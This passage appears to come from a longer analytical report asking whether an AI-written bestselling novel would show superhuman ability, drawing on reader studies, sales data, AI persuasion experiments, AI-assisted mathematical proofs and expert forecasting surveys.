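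*Bot or not*, by Sydney Sears and Deena Skolnick Weisberg of Villanova University, compared three complete human stories from established literary journals with three that ChatGPT wrote on similar themes. Each of 1,682 American adults read one of the six. On average, readers rated the AI stories as better and more absorbing. The study used an old model, which The Indian Express' *AI-written stories fool readers just fine* identifies as ChatGPT 4.0, so a current model might do better still. But with only three stories on each side, one unusually difficult journal story could have lowered the human average considerably.

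Another 905 people read one story by a human and one by an AI on the same theme and guessed which was which. Il Foglio's *If the stories written by AI are more in line* (2026) reports that 39% were right in one test and 52% in the other, where random guessing would give 50%. With several hundred people in each test, 39% is too low to be explained by chance. Those readers evidently had an idea of what human writing looks like, and the AI story fitted that idea better than the human one did. People who knew AI systems well did better than others, but people who claimed a literary background did worse.

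In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz that showed readers five pairs of short passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report in the current version of their paper that 54% of more than 86,000 participants preferred the AI text. The large audience does not make up for the small number of passages or the way the newspaper chose them. *AI or Humans?* (2026), a blog post about the quiz, points out that Claude picked the human passages as well as writing its own versions, and that some of the human passages were not especially good.

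In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026), human judges rated stories on 11 aspects of creativity without knowing who or what wrote them. The AI stories scored significantly higher than the human ones on authenticity and elaboration, and there was no significant difference on the other nine. The authenticity result is a little odd, since that is the quality people most often say AI writing lacks.

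### When readers know that an AI wrote it

If a publisher printed a machine's name on the cover, buyers would know that AI wrote the book, unlike readers in a blind comparison. Sears and Weisberg told half their readers that a person had written the story and half that ChatGPT had, regardless of who had written it. Both human and AI stories got better ratings when readers believed that a person had written them. They wrote that "people actually prefer AI-generated stories while believing that these stories are worse."

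Other experiments mostly agree. *Lit bots beware*, from the University of Michigan, reports that people rated creative writing lower when they learned that AI had produced all or part of it, even when the researchers tried to reduce this aversion. In *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI*, Haverals and Martin (2025) used passages from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one small incident in many styles. They gave 556 people and 13 AI models these passages and versions by GPT-4, sometimes identifying the author. Both the people and the models were biased towards writing attributed to a person.

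*Know Your Author* (2026) is an exception. Its 254 participants rated short stories 4.72 on average when the label named a human author, 4.52 when it named an AI and 4.37 when there was no label. None of the differences was statistically significant, but the margin of error on the 0.2 gap between the human and AI labels is about 0.4, so the experiment could easily have missed a penalty of half a point. The result is some reason to doubt that the penalty is always large, but very little reason to think it is zero.

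Liking a work may also affect who people believe made it. *Beauty Is Human* (2026), a study of pictures, found that people tended to credit the works they liked to human artists, whatever their real source. If readers do the same with novels, they will notice AI mainly in books they dislike, and go on thinking that they have never enjoyed a novel written by AI. The study did not establish whether the liking or the belief comes first. It also included no purchases, so the effect of a label on sales remains a guess.

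The penalty would make poor sales of an openly AI-written novel hard to interpret. They might reflect the text or only the label, much as Robert Galbraith's poor sales reflected an unknown name. Strong sales despite the penalty would be more impressive, unless people bought the book out of curiosity.

### From 450 words to 100,000

A novel of 100,000 words is as long as about 220 of the excerpts in the 2025 experiment, but winning 220 separate comparisons would not make it a good novel. If 1% of a system's passages contained a mistake that spoils the plot, such as a dead character reappearing alive, a novel of 220 passages would have about an 89% chance of containing at least one. A test of isolated excerpts would not reveal these mistakes, because the excerpts have no earlier chapters to contradict.

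Short tests also miss the problem of repetition. A reader may vote for an excerpt because of a striking comparison between grief and weather, but the same reader would give up on a novel that repeated it forty times.

Chakrabarty and colleagues give two reasons for using excerpts. An excerpt isolates the voice, style and quality that a writer has to sustain over any length, and the models of the time could not maintain plot, theme and quality over thousands of words without help. They add that people also write novels piece by piece, so the quality of an excerpt still matters. In the University of Michigan's *When AI learns an author’s voice, even experts prefer it* (2026), Dhillon calls coherence across a whole book the bigger challenge. He expects models to imitate a voice before they can write a strong novel without guidance, and thinks the realistic method for now is for a writer to redirect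 the model and edit its output scene by scene. A book written that way would be AI-assisted, and the writer would deserve much of the credit for its structure.

Findings about book-length AI fiction mostly support him. *AutoFiction* describes a website with 41 AI-generated books, where readers can review whole books or comment on single paragraphs. Readers found interesting descriptions and ideas, but also weak dialogue, distracting details, repeated concepts and poor coherence over long stretches. They knew that AI had written the books, which may explain some of their criticism, but it is unlikely to explain specific observations such as chapter 20 repeating chapter 6.

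Getting people to read whole books for an experiment is difficult. *Who Wrote the Book?* (2026) evaluated AI-generated books averaging 49,000 words. Readers saw five passages from each book and then answered questions about the book overall. They agreed only weakly with each other, scoring 0.17 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The paper attributes this partly to the books' length, which made the story hard to follow.

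Some researchers use AI models as judges instead. *From Personas to Plot* (2026) compared four ways of generating stories of 20 and 100 pages by having two models grade them. People checked a sample of the grades and mostly found them justified. Grading by models may be good enough for ranking the methods, but it would be a poor way to compare AI novels with human ones. In *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity*, a model judged the same stories as the human readers without knowing who had written which. It strongly favoured the AI-generated stories and gave every one of them a perfect score for originality.

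Newer models are better than those of the 2025 experiment. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, report that their specialised writing model outperforms GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 on writing quality. They argue that ordinary chatbots learn to avoid deception and moral ambiguity, which fiction often needs. But outperforming other models doesn't show that theirs has reached the human level in the paper's title. Wilkens (2026), in *AI as a Tool for Simulation-Based Experiments in Literary Studies*, wrote that nobody had yet shown current systems producing high-quality, book-length narratives that reliably keep to a chosen style or cultural setting. They might still be able to write a good novel with a freer choice of subject.

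Current models also tend to build stories differently from people. *StoryScope* (2026) gave five models prompts made from 10,272 human stories. According to 404 Media, the models included GPT 5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The AI stories more often kept to a single plotline, tied up their loose ends and spelled out their themes. Human stories moved around more in time and did more to connect their subplots to the main themes. These differences would barely show in a 450-word scene, but over a whole novel they might make the AI version feel thin, though perhaps also easier to read.

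### Whether general readers are the right judges

Many of these results are open to the objection that what general readers like is not the same as literary quality. The results for the prompted models of 2025 support this objection, since general readers chose the models' excerpts 57% of the time and trained writers only 27%. Chakrabarty and Dhillon found that general readers mostly praised writing that was clear, well organised or moving, and often said it was "easier to follow". Trained writers discussed the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and how particular images or sentences served the meaning.

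*LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026) reports a study in which people were given ten pairs of stories, one of each pair by GPT-4o, and chose the kitschier one without being told who wrote them. They picked the AI story in 59.5% of ratings. Among people who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content, the figure was 85.1%.

Expert opinion has limits too. The 28 experts agreed with one another much more than the general readers did. On writing quality in the prompting condition, their agreement was 0.41, compared with 0.08 for general readers, on a scale from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement). But this may partly reflect their training, since they had attended similar programmes, which teach people to value similar things. They also cannot easily dismiss the fine-tuned excerpts, because they preferred them to their colleagues' work. Chakrabarty and Dhillon told them this and interviewed 21 of them.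 Many said they no longer trusted themselves to tell good AI writing from human writing. Some decided that the value of writing lies in the process and intention behind it. They may be right, but a blind test cannot measure that kind of value.

One reply to the objection is that general readers buy most books, while MFA graduates make up a tiny part of the market. A novel becomes a bestseller by pleasing enough general readers. If they find AI prose easier to follow, that could be a commercial advantage even where critics consider it a fault. This reply seems right about sales. But it also means that a system could write a bestseller without being an exceptional writer by expert standards, so the objection still matters to anyone who treats the book as evidence of great ability.

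Even when the question is sales, though, preferring an excerpt is very different from buying a novel. Participants earned about 15 dollars an hour to read passages they had not chosen, mostly in the style of literary authors. People who buy a novel spend their own money, pick the genre and can stop reading after a chapter.

Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, provide some evidence from real purchases. They ran the full texts of 14,419 self-published novels on Amazon through an AI-text detector and matched the results with daily sales. None of the books disclosed whether they contained AI text, so buyers were roughly like readers in a blind test. Books with more than 25% AI text made up 20% of the titles but 12.1% of the copies sold around launch, while books with no detected AI text made up 62.9% of the titles and 71.7% of the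 copies sold. On average, a book with more than 25% AI text therefore sold about half as many copies as one with none detected.

If people bought books according to which excerpts they preferred, the blind tests would suggest the opposite result. Perhaps the weaknesses of AI writing appear only at full length, and reviewers then warn other buyers. But people who generate books quickly may spend less on covers and advertising, or choose more crowded genres. The study cannot fully separate these explanations. The detector may also have classed some books by fine-tuned models as human, and if those sold well, the true sales gap would be smaller.

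Some books with substantial AI text sold far more than the average. By the second quarter of 2026, such books accounted for about 20% of the copies sold in the sample, up from almost none in early 2023, though there were also many more of them. The most successful one had neither a famous publisher nor a literary prize, but it sold 80,431 copies and took in $643,000, which is close to the French sales of Orélien's novel. A person may have written up to three quarters of it, and its total sales do not show whether it sold enough in any one week to reach a major bestseller list.

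## What counts as doing something no human can do

Even if a machine had written every word of the self-published book that sold 80,431 copies, many novelists would still have sold more. But "no human can do it" has several meanings. People use the phrase for a chess engine that beats the world champion, a proof nobody had found before, and a program that does a year's paperwork in an afternoon. The table separates six meanings, gives an example of each, and shows whether one bestselling novel would qualify.

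| Meaning | Case | Does one bestseller qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Beyond the average person | A language model that competes evenly with experienced debaters | Yes |
| Beyond every living individual | A chess engine | No; other novelists do as well or better |
| Not yet done by anyone | A proof about the equations of fluid flow | No; people wrote bestsellers long before computers |
| Beyond any group of people, given time | Checking trillions of cases of a conjecture about prime numbers | No |
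| Beyond any person at that speed or cost | 370 novels in under two years | Only if records show that the system wrote it unusually fast or cheaply |
| Beyond any one person in range of skills | Models of one family that persuade donors, search genomes and prove theorems | No; it is one skill |

Every novel is "not yet done by anyone" in the trivial sense that nobody has written that exact text before, but so is most everyday writing, such as a shopping list.

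### Better than every individual

*This House Debates AI* reports a result comparable to writing a single bestseller. Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024, took part in 100 debates against 20 experienced human debaters, with five people judging each debate. The model won 51.2% of the time and ranked sixth out of 21 by average score. Most people would do far worse against such opponents, but five of the debaters scored higher than the model.

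Chess engines are in a different position. Chess ratings predict results with a simple formula:

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{d/400}}$$

Here d is the gap between two players' ratings and E is the share of the points the weaker player should expect, with a draw worth half a point. Magnus Carlsen's peak of 2882 is the highest rating any human has reached, and the best engines are at about 3,600. At that gap, Carlsen could expect about 1.6 points from 100 games. The figure is rough, because engines earn their ratings mostly by playing other engines, but nobody seriously doubts that the engine would win. That confidence comes from thousands of games, so one bestseller, which is more like a single win, would be weaker evidence.

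People often cite move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol as something no human could have done. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, beat Lee, one of the best players in the world, four games to one in March 2016. The move looked so odd that some commentators took it for a mistake. According to DeepMind, the program had calculated about a one in 10,000 chance that a human would play it.

That number measures only how unlikely a human was to choose the move. Any beginner could have put a stone there, but seeing that the move was good and then winning with it was hard. Two games later, Lee won with a move that AlphaGo had rated about equally unlikely, so people can surprise machines too. Professionals have also adopted some of the openings that AlphaGo and its successors favoured. AlphaGo's record is better evidence that it surpassed every human. That record includes 60 online games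 that a later version won against top professionals without a loss.

### A verbal skill measured by its audience

Persuasion is closer to writing a novel than to playing Go, because success depends on how people respond, not on the rules of a game. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with several groups of skilled people in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations.

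In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with a policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about a non-political topic. For each group of human persuaders, the table shows how many more points they moved participants than the control conversation did, and how much larger the AI's effect was than theirs.

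| Persuaders | Number | Effect, in points | AI's lead, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional fundraisers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last row compares the debaters with the AI in the same experiment, and the other rows use the AI's average over all three.

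The AI's opponents were strong debaters, including four world champions. They chose the topics themselves and had about eight hours of paid preparation, with prizes of up to £1,000. In the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations.

The highest estimate of any one person's persuasiveness was 9.9 points, against 13.9 for the AI. But this covers only the 275 people tested in the first two experiments, and Hackenburg and colleagues say that experienced salespeople, negotiators or politicians might do better. They also estimate a 0.09% chance that a new person from the tournament group would be more persuasive than the AI. If the most persuasive tenth of Britain's roughly 54 million adults resemble that group, almost 5,000 people could still beat the AI. The true number could easily be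 zero or much larger, because the estimate assumes that ability follows a normal curve, and that assumption is least reliable at the extremes. It is therefore safer to say that the AI is more persuasive than nearly everyone than to say that it is more persuasive than every living person.

The AI's advantage also came from speed. It replied almost at once with 294 words on average, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, plus or minus about 1.7 points. The AI made about 37 factual claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 at human speed. The number of claims predicted how persuasive a conversation was better than the number of *accurate* claims did.

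Writing fast is part of the skill in a live conversation, so it is fair to call the unrestricted AI superhuman at this task. That advantage would not carry over to a novel, because readers cannot tell whether a chapter took a minute or a year, and a novelist who tripled the number of facts on each page would probably lose readers. The restricted AI, which was about as good as a coached champion, is a better indication of how well AI would write fiction.

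In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised donations by 21.3 pence on average, compared with 6.6 pence for professionals from a firm that had raised money for the same charity for years. About four and a half months later, neither the AI nor the professionals had a detectable effect on a new donation. The effect on political attitudes also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for human persuaders. An AI can therefore have a superhuman immediate effect on an audience that doesn't last, just as a novel can sell very well in its first week and have few readers a year later.

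### Whether being first means that nobody else could

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had wondered for about 90 years whether the equations allow a smooth flow to reach infinite speed in a finite time. The question is one of seven Millennium Prize problems, each with a million-dollar prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. The proof describes a vortex that spirals inwards, gets thinner and speeds up without limit.

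The result covers the version of the problem in which a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, a version the official statement allows. According to OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), a group of about 10,000 AI agents running an unreleased model found the result within 88 hours. Writing the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, took another 17 hours. The programmer Simon Willison calculated that the text the agents generated on all the problems they tried would have cost $15 million at the public price of GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model already on sale.

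Lean checks that a proof follows from its assumptions, but people still have to check that the code matches the written paper. In October a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge reported that it does not, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen thinks the code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs. So the result is probably right, but the paper may not explain the proof that Lean checked.

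On October 6 OpenAI released 722 more manuscripts, covering 372 groups of results. International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the model had attempted about 4,000 problems and that an independent panel of mathematicians OpenAI consulted did not endorse the findings. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew three within 24 hours. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*, a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of the three and affected the other two, and OpenAI revised 14 more manuscripts. Those 17 papers are 2.4% of the total, which is a minimum for the share with problems, since nobody can check 700 research papers in a day.

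It is also hard to verify that a result is new. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results in an earlier batch from GPT-6 Astra used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them.

Suppose, though, that all the important results are correct and new. It still would not follow that people could not have found them. Every theorem is unproved until somebody proves it. Fermat's Last Theorem was open for more than 350 years before Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and it was evidently not beyond human ability in the 1980s. If all one knows about a problem is that it has been open for T years, and one treats today as a random moment in its life, the chance that somebody solves it in the next t years is

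$$P = \frac{t}{T + t}$$

For a problem that has been open for 90 years, this rule gives a 10% chance of being solved in the next ten years and 50% in the next 90. The rule is crude and ignores how many more mathematicians there are now than in the past. But it shows why a long wait is weak evidence that people would never have succeeded.

How close people already were to a solution is better evidence. OpenAI started its effort after hearing a rumour about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. They turned out to have solved a closely related problem about fluids without viscosity, also with AI's help.

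In a second case, OpenAI announced in October that a model had proved half of another Millennium problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s, and a committee of five physicists accepted it on November 10. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* quotes Edward Witten, who helped write the official statement of the problem, as saying that "if there had been ten Balabans, this would have been done by the 1990s". If he is right, the model was the first to do something that a small group of very good people could have done thirty years earlier.

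The best candidate for something beyond human mathematicians is a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. On November 20, Alpöge released a proof he had developed with Anthropic's model Claude. Two organisations that maintain Lean and its library of mathematics certified it the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The formal proof is about 17 million lines long, and no human yet fully understands it. In Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*, Alpöge says that he chose the approach, but that Claude then "far outpaced" him and supplied key steps.

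Even here, a person might have been able to find a proof, although nobody understood this one within two weeks. International Business Times also mentions a rival human proof that appeared on the same day. If that proof is correct, people have proved the result too.

Cases like these will probably become harder to judge, because once a proof is public, nobody can tell whether people would have reached it without help. The mathematician Terence Tao, in a comment quoted by Willison (2026), warns that even a rumour can now set off a massive AI effort before the original project has matured. If that happens, the human attempt needed for comparison may never be finished.

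### Beyond any group of people

Checking cases of the Riemann hypothesis on a large scale also seems to be beyond any group of people working by hand. The hypothesis is that all the important zeros of a certain function, the inputs for which it equals zero, lie on one line. According to Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, Dave Platt and Tim Trudgian used computers in 2021 to confirm this for trillions of zeros. If 10,000 people each checked one zero an hour by hand, for 2,000 hours a year, they would need 50,000 years to check a trillion.

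Yet the program that did this is as narrow a tool as a pocket calculator.

Whether a task is beyond a group of people depends heavily on both the equipment they may use and the time they have. Under the standard of Genewein and colleagues, the experts have the technology of 2010, so they could write a similar program. With unlimited time, people with pencils could work through every step of any program, including a language model, so a standard that says "given time" needs to specify how much. A model with 100 billion parameters needs about 200 billion operations to produce one word or part of a word. If 10,000 people each did one operation every ten seconds during working hours, they would need about 28 years to produce it.

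### Hundreds of novels in two years

Coral Hart told *The Guardian* that she has written 370 novels with AI since 2025, which averages about one every two days through mid-November 2026. She publishes under 21 pen names, according to Entangled Text. The novel count is her own, and how much of the writing she and the AI each did is not public.

Hart's rate of around 200 books a year may be only slightly above the human record, though it sounds impossible for a human. Guinness World Records credits the Brazilian writer Ryoki Inoue with over 1,000 books, and he reportedly wrote most of them in about six years, long before language models existed. That would be around 170 a year. Inoue's were mostly short pulp novels, so the comparison depends on the length of Hart's. Barbara Cartland, who wrote more than 700 books, is famous for producing 23 novels in a single year, less than an eighth of Hart's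 rate.

Hart's own work is probably the slowest part of her process. A model can generate a novel's worth of text in well under a day, and if nobody read the results, it could produce thousands of novels a year. No human could match that, but a reader who didn't already know how long a book took to write couldn't tell from the text. Georges Simenon often finished a novel in less than two weeks, Donna Tartt takes about ten years, and both have sold millions of copies.

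Similarly, a system that wrote ordinary thrillers for a few dollars each would let a publisher bring out books for very small audiences, but the low cost would not make the books any better.

### Who found the enzyme

It can also be unclear whether the machine did the thing at all. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (September 23, 2026) announced the first result from the company's new biology laboratory. Claude had found an unusual group of genes in viruses that infect bacteria. The genes resemble CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool.

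About 950 Claude agents searched a DNA database for 21 hours, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. They found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and chose 20 for a closer look, which would have taken an expert weeks or months. If every agent worked the whole time, they did about 20,000 hours of work, or ten working years for one person. The agents together may therefore have spent far longer on the task than an expert would have, but they finished sooner because there were so many of them.

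The enzyme was already known. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system*, Anthropic claims that Claude was apparently the first to recognise the wider system around it, including a second protein and the repeating stretches of DNA. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, disputes this. He told reporters that his group had studied these enzymes for four years and made the key discovery more than a year earlier, but had not published it.

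Mestre's group had also been using Claude to write code and draft manuscripts, and had shared important findings with it. In The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), Mestre raises the possibility that Anthropic used this material to train later models. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published work on the system, that it had not trained Claude on any user transcripts and that its biologists had no access to them.

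If Mestre's dates are right, people had already made the discovery, however Claude came to it. His concern about training affects how much ability the discovery shows. If Claude worked it out independently, it found in less than a day what had taken a specialist group up to three years, which is impressive as a feat of speed. If the answer was somewhere in its training data, the search was partly recall. One way to find out would be to repeat the search with a model whose training ended before Mestre's group first discussed the system with Claude.

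OpenAI's account of its Navier–Stokes proof raises a similar doubt. The company says its researchers and agents saw none of Alpöge and Buckmaster's work before its release, but it cannot rule out that anonymised data from their use of its products helped to improve its models. Novelists also paste unpublished chapters into chatbots. If one of those chatbots later wrote a bestseller with a strikingly original plot, a novelist might come forward with an older draft that has the same plot.

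### Whether speed and range could be enough

In 2026, different versions of Claude raised more money than professional fundraisers, found the enzyme system, and supplied key steps in a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. One person is very unlikely to be able to do all three, but people at a large university probably could between them, and nobody calls a university superintelligent. The range of tasks a system can do is also weak evidence of how well it does any one of them.

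Speed and range together make a much better case. A system might be only as good as a competent expert, but in every field, and run as thousands of fast copies. It could then put more working hours into a problem in a month than a whole research field does in years. Experts fail at many things because they run out of time, so this system would succeed at many things that no human or organisation could finish. In his 2014 book, Bostrom counts a mind that can do everything a human mind can, but much faster, as one form of superintelligence.

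Recent mathematics gives the argument some support. Ten thousand agents working for 88 hours would amount to 880,000 hours, or 440 working years. If ten people as good as Balaban would have been enough for the physics problem, ten thousand copies of a machine as good as Balaban should be more than enough.

The price of such efforts is also likely to fall. Genewein and colleagues conservatively estimate that the cost of a fixed amount of AI work drops at least fourfold a year. At that rate, work that costs $15 million today would cost about $14 in ten years. They argue that this could transform the economy even if AI systems never became more capable.

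The argument is right that speed and range could be enough, but only for a system that is already an expert at every part of the work. Large numbers do not make up for missing ability. In 1999 Garry Kasparov played chess over the internet against more than 50,000 people, who voted on each move with advice from several strong young players. He won after four months. A vote may not be the best way to use 50,000 people, but most of them could not have found the right moves however long they looked.

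Speed also helps much less when it is hard to tell good work from bad. In mathematics, agents can try thousands of bad arguments because Lean rejects them automatically. Nothing like Lean exists for novels. Suppose a system writes n drafts whose quality varies along a normal curve, and a judge picks the one that seems best. The expected quality of the chosen draft, compared with the average draft, is

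$$G = r \, m_n$$

where r is the correlation between the judge's scores and true quality, and mₙ is how far the best of n drafts should be above the average. Both G and mₙ are in standard deviations, the usual measure of spread. With 1,000 drafts, mₙ is about 3.2. A perfect judge would therefore gain 3.2 standard deviations, while a judge with a correlation of 0.3 would gain only about 1.0. A perfect judge could get the same result from just four drafts. A machine that writes a thousand novels in a day has gained very little if its only way of choosing between them is a poor one.

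Human readers could judge better, but they are slow. Biology has the same problem because human scientists still carry out Anthropic's experiments, and no one yet knows what the new enzyme system does. A system that read DNA a hundred times faster would still have to wait for the bacteria to grow.

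## Expert surveys and bets that name a bestseller as a milestone

Since 2016, surveys have asked AI researchers when a machine could write a bestseller and when machines could do every task better than people. The researchers expected the first milestone to come 12 years before the second in the 2016 survey, and about 17 years before it in the 2023 survey. This suggests only weakly that they see such a book as a step towards human-level AI rather than a sign of superintelligence, because the surveys' definitions almost guarantee that order.

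### The question and the dates

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) surveyed 352 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. The survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, one of which was to "write a novel or short story" that is "good enough to make it to the New York Times best-seller list". Each task went to a random subset of respondents, and only 27 answered this one. Their combined forecast gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do it by 2049.

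Respondents gave only two tasks later dates than the bestseller. They expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition less than a year after the bestseller, and to prove publishable theorems routinely in about 2059. They expected a song good enough for the US Top 40 in about 2027. Both the song and the book have to please a large public, so respondents may have thought that a novel's length made it much harder.

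The same survey included a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which arrives when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Some respondents answered a similar question about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply. AI Impacts, a research group that helped run the first survey, has since repeated it, keeping the wording of the bestseller task in the 2022 and 2023 rounds. The table gives the year by which each combined forecast reached a 50% probability, with the number of answers in brackets where available.

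| Round | Respondents | Bestseller | HLMI | All occupations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 2049 (27) | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | After about 2036 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | About 2030 (about 250) | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | Unclear whether asked | 2042 | 2098 |

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) gives the HLMI and occupation dates for 2022 and 2023. AI Impacts reported that the expected wait for a bestseller fell by more than half between those rounds, bringing the expected date to about 2030. If the wait was about seven years in 2023, it must have been more than 14 years in 2022, and the table's rough date for the 2022 round is based on that. The December 2024 figures come from Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian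 news report on the round that AI Impacts published in September 2026.

Another survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), went back to respondents from 2016 and also asked about a bestselling novel. It does not belong in the table because it reworded many questions and changed the definition of HLMI, as AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) points out.

Between 2022 and 2023, the predicted date for the bestseller moved unusually far, while the 32 tasks moved only one year earlier on average. Grace and colleagues tested each change among the respondents who had named years for fixed probabilities. For the bestseller, the typical answer fell by about six years (confidence interval 2.4 to 9.7), and the p-value of 0.0038 was the lowest of any task. With 32 tasks, there would be about an 11% chance of at least one p-value that low even if no opinions had changed. But seven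 tasks had p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce one or two, so some of the changes were almost certainly real. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and many respondents had probably seen it write a story by the time they answered the second one.

### How 250 opinions become one date

Each respondent gives three pairs of years and probabilities. Half of them name the years by which they see a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that the task will be feasible. The others give the chance that it will be feasible within 10, 20 and 50 years. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each person's answers and average the curves:

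$$F(t) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F_i(t)$$

Here Fᵢ(t) is the probability person i assigns to the task being feasible by year t, and n is the number of people. The published date is the year when F reaches 50%.

That date can be one that no respondent expects. Suppose half the respondents are sure that a machine could write a bestseller within five years, and the other half are sure it will take at least 40. The average curve would then reach 50% somewhere between five and 40 years, at a point that depends on small details of how the researchers drew the curves. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both fitting the curves and averaging them involve judgement.

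The papers plot the range around the bestseller date without printing the numbers, but the HLMI answers show how widely researchers disagree. In 2016, researchers with first degrees from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with first degrees from North America expected it in 74. The combined forecast in 2023 gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Forecasts also depend on how the question is asked. In 2023, people who named years for fixed probabilities put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. This difference is as large as the gap between the bestseller and HLMI. It probably affects the dates more than their order, because the fixed-years form tends to make all the forecasts later.

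### What the order shows

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) requires machines to do *every* task better than human workers, including writing bestsellers, so respondents who answer consistently cannot put HLMI before the bestseller. The order would be the same even if they thought that such a book required almost superhuman ability, so only the size of the gap between the two dates is informative.

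The gap depends heavily on the wording. In 2023, respondents' forecast for the bestseller was about 17 years earlier than for HLMI but about 86 years earlier than for the automation of all occupations, although those two end points sound nearly the same. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues say in the 2025 journal version of the paper that they don't know why. Both gaps suggest that respondents expected a system to write a bestseller well before it could do everything else, which fits the idea of an uneven profile. The published dates come from averages over different groups of people, so they don't show how many individuals held that view. AI Impacts has released the anonymised answers, so someone could check this for the people who answered both questions.

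AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) also asked a question closer to superintelligence, about how likely machines "vastly better than humans at all professions" would be after HLMI. The median answer was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. Together, the medians suggest a bestseller in about 2030, HLMI in 2047 and superintelligence between 2049 and 2077. This sequence is the best evidence in the surveys that researchers don't regard a bestseller as a sign of superintelligence. But the question also counted machines that were only "vastly cheaper" than people, so the estimate for superintelligence partly concerns price.

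Researchers still seem to distinguish AGI from superintelligence. Cybernews, a technology news site, surveyed 103 of them in October 2026. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22.3% thought AGI already existed, but only 5.9% thought superintelligence did.

The researchers may not be good judges of how hard it is to write a bestseller, because most of them know machine learning but have no special knowledge of fiction or publishing. Their record in mathematics, a field closer to their own, is already doubtful. In 2023 they expected AI to need another 27 years, until 2050, to solve a long-standing problem such as a Millennium Prize problem without further human input. That is three years after their date for machines that can do everything. OpenAI's agents apparently solved such a problem in 2026, while it is still uncertain whether any system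 can write a bestseller without help. If the proof stands and the agents worked as independently as the question requires, the respondents were wrong to expect the bestseller first.

Survey respondents may also differ from the field as a whole. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about AI's potential, which would make the dates too early. Portfolio reports that the 2024 sample probably has too few researchers from the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. These researchers may well expect faster progress, so having too few of them would make the dates too late.

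### Good enough, feasible and done

The survey's task requires a text good enough for the *New York Times* bestseller list, whether or not anyone publishes it. The task counts as feasible as soon as one of the best-resourced laboratories "could implement it in less than a year if they chose to". A forecast of 2030 for the task therefore does not predict that an AI-written novel will reach the list that year. A laboratory might reach that point in 2030 and choose not to write a novel. If it did write one, the book would still need a publisher, several months of editing and some luck.

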